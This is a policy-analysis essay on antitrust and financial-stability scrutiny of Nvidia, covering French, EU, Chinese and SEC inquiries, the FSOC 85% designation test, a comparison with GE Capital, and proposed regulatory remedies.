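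Reuters reported in 2024 that France's competition authority was preparing charges against Nvidia, but two years later the authority still hadn't decided whether to bring any. On 9 July 2026 its chief investigator said the inquiry was nearing its end, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. His team can close the case or issue a statement of objections, which means there are enough grounds to proceed. Nvidia could then reply before the authority's board ruled. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual revenue, or $21.6 billion based on Nvidia's revenue of about $216 billion for the year to January 2026. That is about one month's profit at its October rate. Actual fines are usually much lower, so an order to change its sales terms might matter more to Nvidia than a fine.

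The European Commission came closest to a finding about market power in December 2024, when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a company whose software divides work among GPUs. The Commission concluded that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs but that the purchase would not harm competition. Its conclusion about dominance was provisional, and the decision did not address whether Nvidia had abused its position.

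Chinese officials approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of which they kept secret. The public ones required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers. China opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its chip export controls, and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025, during trade talks between the two countries. According to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's annual report, regulators objected to the weaker products Nvidia sold in China to comply with the American controls. Nvidia could face fines and restrictions on its business there.

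Nvidia could hardly have kept selling Chinese customers the same products without breaking American law, so the finding is better evidence of China's leverage over Nvidia than of Nvidia's abuse of a monopoly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has since raised the opposite concern. On 2 December 2026 he said that, to win China's approval, Nvidia had agreed not to move critical technology to the United States. According to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), he attributed this to a private interview with Nvidia's general counsel. He didn't say which technology was involved or whether the promise still applied, and Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of the secret conditions.

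### How much an open inquiry proves

Authorities investigate many dominant companies, including some that have done nothing wrong. If they investigated 80% of dominant firms that break the law and 50% of those that don't, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Nvidia had broken the law should raise that estimate to only about 62% after learning of an inquiry. The true percentages are unknown, but an inquiry would be strong evidence of wrongdoing only if authorities rarely investigated innocent firms.

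The absence of complaints or findings is also weak evidence that Nvidia has done nothing wrong, because customers who fear late deliveries may not complain and inquiries into sales terms take years. Contracts, delivery records and internal messages would be much better evidence than the number of countries that have opened a case. Investigators can demand these documents, but the public usually sees them only if there is a formal decision or a trial.

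### The 85% test

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. By a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary, the council can put a non-bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten financial stability. The Fed can then require the company to hold more capital and to plan for its own failure.

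The council can do this only to a company that is "predominantly engaged in financial activities", meaning that at least 85% of its consolidated revenue comes from such activities or at least 85% of its consolidated assets relate to them. The Fed counts a company that met one of these thresholds in either of its last two financial years.

Nvidia fails the revenue test by a wide margin. Nvidia (2026) reported $96.2 billion of revenue for the July quarter, of which $89.0 billion, or 93%, came from its data-centre business. It also reported $24.1 billion of other income for the half-year, mostly gains on shares. Even if all of that counted as financial revenue, it would be only 12% of the half-year total.

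Nvidia comes closer to meeting the asset test. The table starts with cash and every kind of security, including shares in customers. Counting all of these may overstate Nvidia's financial assets, because an industrial company's cash doesn't necessarily relate to financial activities.

| What counts as financial | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities | $84.8 billion (41% of assets) | $150.5 billion (47%) |
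| Cash, securities and customers' unpaid bills | $123.3 billion (60%) | $213.6 billion (67%) |
| Legal minimum | 85% | 85% |

To reach the 85% threshold with its other assets unchanged, Nvidia would need about $960 billion of cash and securities, more than six times what it had in July. The council therefore can't designate Nvidia, however much damage the company's failure might do.

The test also doesn't capture Nvidia's largest guarantees. Nvidia could double its guarantees without getting any closer to the threshold, because a guarantee of $105 billion adds far less than that to its assets and may bring in more chip sales, which lower the financial share of revenue.

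### General Electric's finance arm

General Electric made jet engines, turbines and medical scanners, and its subsidiary GE Capital lent money to companies and consumers. GE Capital relied heavily on short-term borrowing, which became scarce in 2008, and the government had to guarantee some of its new debt. In July 2013 the council designated GE Capital, which had more than $500 billion of assets. It did not designate the parent company, which still got most of its revenue from industry.

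GE Capital then sold most of its lending businesses. By June 2016 it had more than halved its assets, cut its use of short-term funding and given up its American banks, so the council ended its designation, which had worked partly by making it costly to remain a large lender.

Nvidia resembles General Electric more than GE Capital. It has no large lending subsidiary, and the parent company signs the guarantees. If Nvidia moved its guarantees and investments into a separate company, that company might meet the 85% test even though Nvidia doesn't. Nvidia therefore has a legal reason to keep its financing and chip business together, although separating them would make the risks easier to see.

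An anti-evasion clause lets the council put a company's financial activities under the Fed's supervision if the company is organised or operates to avoid the law. Nvidia has an obvious commercial reason to support its customers, so officials would struggle to show that it was evading the law.

GE Capital was also more exposed than Nvidia to a sudden loss of funding. In July 2026, Nvidia had only $1.0 billion of debt due within a year, so it couldn't fail just because lenders refused to renew short-term loans. The cost of its guarantees would build more slowly, as customers failed and leases began.

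Regulators can still limit the risk through rules on lenders. The Fed generally caps a large bank's exposure to any one company at 25% of the bank's core capital, and it counts the guaranteed part of a loan as exposure to the guarantor. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of core capital lends $6 billion to each of ten neoclouds, and Nvidia guarantees half of every loan. The bank's exposure to each neocloud is well below the $25 billion limit, but its exposure to Nvidia is $30 billion, which is above the limit. The rule doesn't cover insurers and pension funds, which are supposed to provide much of the money in Nvidia's $500 billion plan. American states supervise insurers separately.

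### What financial authorities have said

In a January 2026 bulletin, the Bank for International Settlements examined how the AI boom's financing was shifting from profits to borrowed money. It found that loans from private credit funds to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The funds charged these companies about the same interest as other borrowers, while stock investors valued AI companies as if they would grow enormously. The BIS explained this difference as either lenders underestimating the risk or shareholders overestimating future profits.

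In its January 2026 economic outlook, the International Monetary Fund forecast global growth of 3.3% for 2026. It estimated that growth would be 0.4 percentage points lower, or about 2.9%, if AI share prices fell moderately, investment in technology declined and credit tightened. That would be a slowdown but not a global recession. The estimate does not account for a default by OpenAI or a payment under Nvidia's guarantees, either of which could make the fall in prices worse.

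The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the largest technology companies, mostly as debt. It said that growing links between AI firms and lenders could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans. That month it also began a stress exercise on private equity and private credit, with final results due in early 2027. The exercise tests how investors would behave in a general downturn and does not test Nvidia itself.

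In July 2026, Federal Reserve officials discussed the risk of an AI setback. But Gomes (2026), a finance professor at the Wharton School, argues in *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that the Fed needs better data on who has borrowed, who would bear the losses and how those losses could spread. He cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion of AI investment through 2028, half of it from outside financing. He doesn't predict another financial crisis, but he warns that higher interest rates would be a poor remedy because they could hurt useful investment while exposing debts the Fed doesn't understand.

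All these warnings concern AI financing in general. They are good evidence that officials take the risk seriously, but they don't show that Nvidia's guarantees are large enough to threaten the banking system.

### The accounting inquiry

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inquiry could reveal whether Nvidia gave investors accurate information. By late November 2026, it was at an early stage, its precise focus was unknown and it could end without charges, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). It may concern Nvidia's financing, its sales through Singapore or something else.

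One possible subject for financial supervision is how Nvidia reports sales by country. In 2025 it switched from using the customer's billing address to using the country of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown. If an American company has its Singapore office pay for chips, the old method counts the sale under Singapore and the new one counts it under the United States. Neither method shows where the chips end up. For the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to Singapore, but said shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue.

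Dayen accuses Nvidia of covering up sales that reached Chinese AI companies through Singapore. He cites an estimate by Culper Research that such sales made up more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue. Culper profits when the shares it criticises fall, so its estimate needs independent support. Reporting sales by headquarters can also be reasonable, and the change to that method alone doesn't show an intention to mislead.

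The SEC can demand records and bring a civil case if Nvidia's accounts or statements misled investors. It could also require Nvidia to correct its figures. It doesn't decide whether Nvidia broke export controls or abused a monopoly, and it can't make the company hold capital against its guarantees. Nvidia's financing could still be risky if the inquiry ended without charges, because a company can report risky guarantees accurately.

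### What governments could do

The least burdensome remedy is disclosure. Nvidia could publish its largest guarantees, the conditions that would trigger them, when payments could fall due, and the share of its revenue from customers it supports. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a much larger total than the roughly $40 billion of neocloud commitments and lease guarantees in Nvidia's August accounts. The difference may come from newer deals or a broader definition, and a standard table would let investors check.

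The case against disclosure is that guaranteed prices are commercially sensitive, and naming a weak borrower could frighten its lenders. Nvidia could address most of this objection by giving regulators the names in confidence and publishing the totals, although someone would still have to act on the information. Congress would probably need to give a regulator clear authority to collect it.

**Limits on investing in customers** address two harms, pressure to buy Nvidia's chips and simultaneous losses across companies. A complete ban on Nvidia alone would give an advantage to Google and Amazon, which won Anthropic's business partly by investing in it, and some neoclouds couldn't borrow without a guarantee. It would be better to let Nvidia invest but forbid it to demand exclusive use of its chips or a veto over a neocloud's customers. This would do little to prevent simultaneous losses. A cap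 on Nvidia's total guarantees, perhaps as a share of its cash and securities, would help more. Regulators should phase in the cap, since a sudden one could cause the failures it is meant to prevent.

A duty to supply customers without discrimination would help buyers who fear punishment for talking to a rival. Nvidia would have to publish its rules for dividing scarce chips, record the date of each order and explain any delay to an independent monitor. A fair rule would still have to allow for unfinished data centres, different products and large discounts for large orders, and Nvidia could use these exceptions to favour some customers. Nvidia might also respond by selling to the highest bidder, which would treat everyone alike, but neoclouds and universities would lose access to prices below the market-clearing level. American courts are reluctant to make a monopolist deal with particular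 customers, so this remedy might need a new law.

Such a duty could also conflict with export controls. A strict duty to supply would have made it harder for Nvidia to cut off Megaspeed before the government did, so the rule would need an exception for suspected smuggling. Nvidia could misuse the exception, which is another reason to have a monitor.

Support for rival chips is meant to reduce buyers' dependence on one company. Governments could pay for software that runs well on several makers' chips, or buy some rival accelerators for their own data centres. This could take years to have an effect. In the meantime, rivals would compete with Nvidia for the same memory and packaging, so subsidies might raise the price of those parts more than they increase the number of chips.

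Support for competition could also make export controls harder to run, because officials would have several large sellers to watch instead of one. This problem would be limited as long as the new competitors also use American technology and rely on TSMC and ASML, since the United States would still have control further up the supply chain. It would lose much more if the support helped a foreign company make good accelerators without American tools.

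Foreign governments may weigh this differently, because American control of the chip supply also gives Washington power over them. G7 ministers said in May 2026 that a summit of competition authorities would examine inputs to AI, including computing power. France hosted the summit on 4 December, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was not a proceeding against any company.

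Public computing capacity would help universities and small developers that can't get chips or afford to rent them. The European Union has planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These would be very useful for research, but OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Public data centres also have to choose among applicants, so governments could end up playing favourites instead of Nvidia. If the centres buy Nvidia's chips, they add to its sales and wait in the same queue as other buyers.
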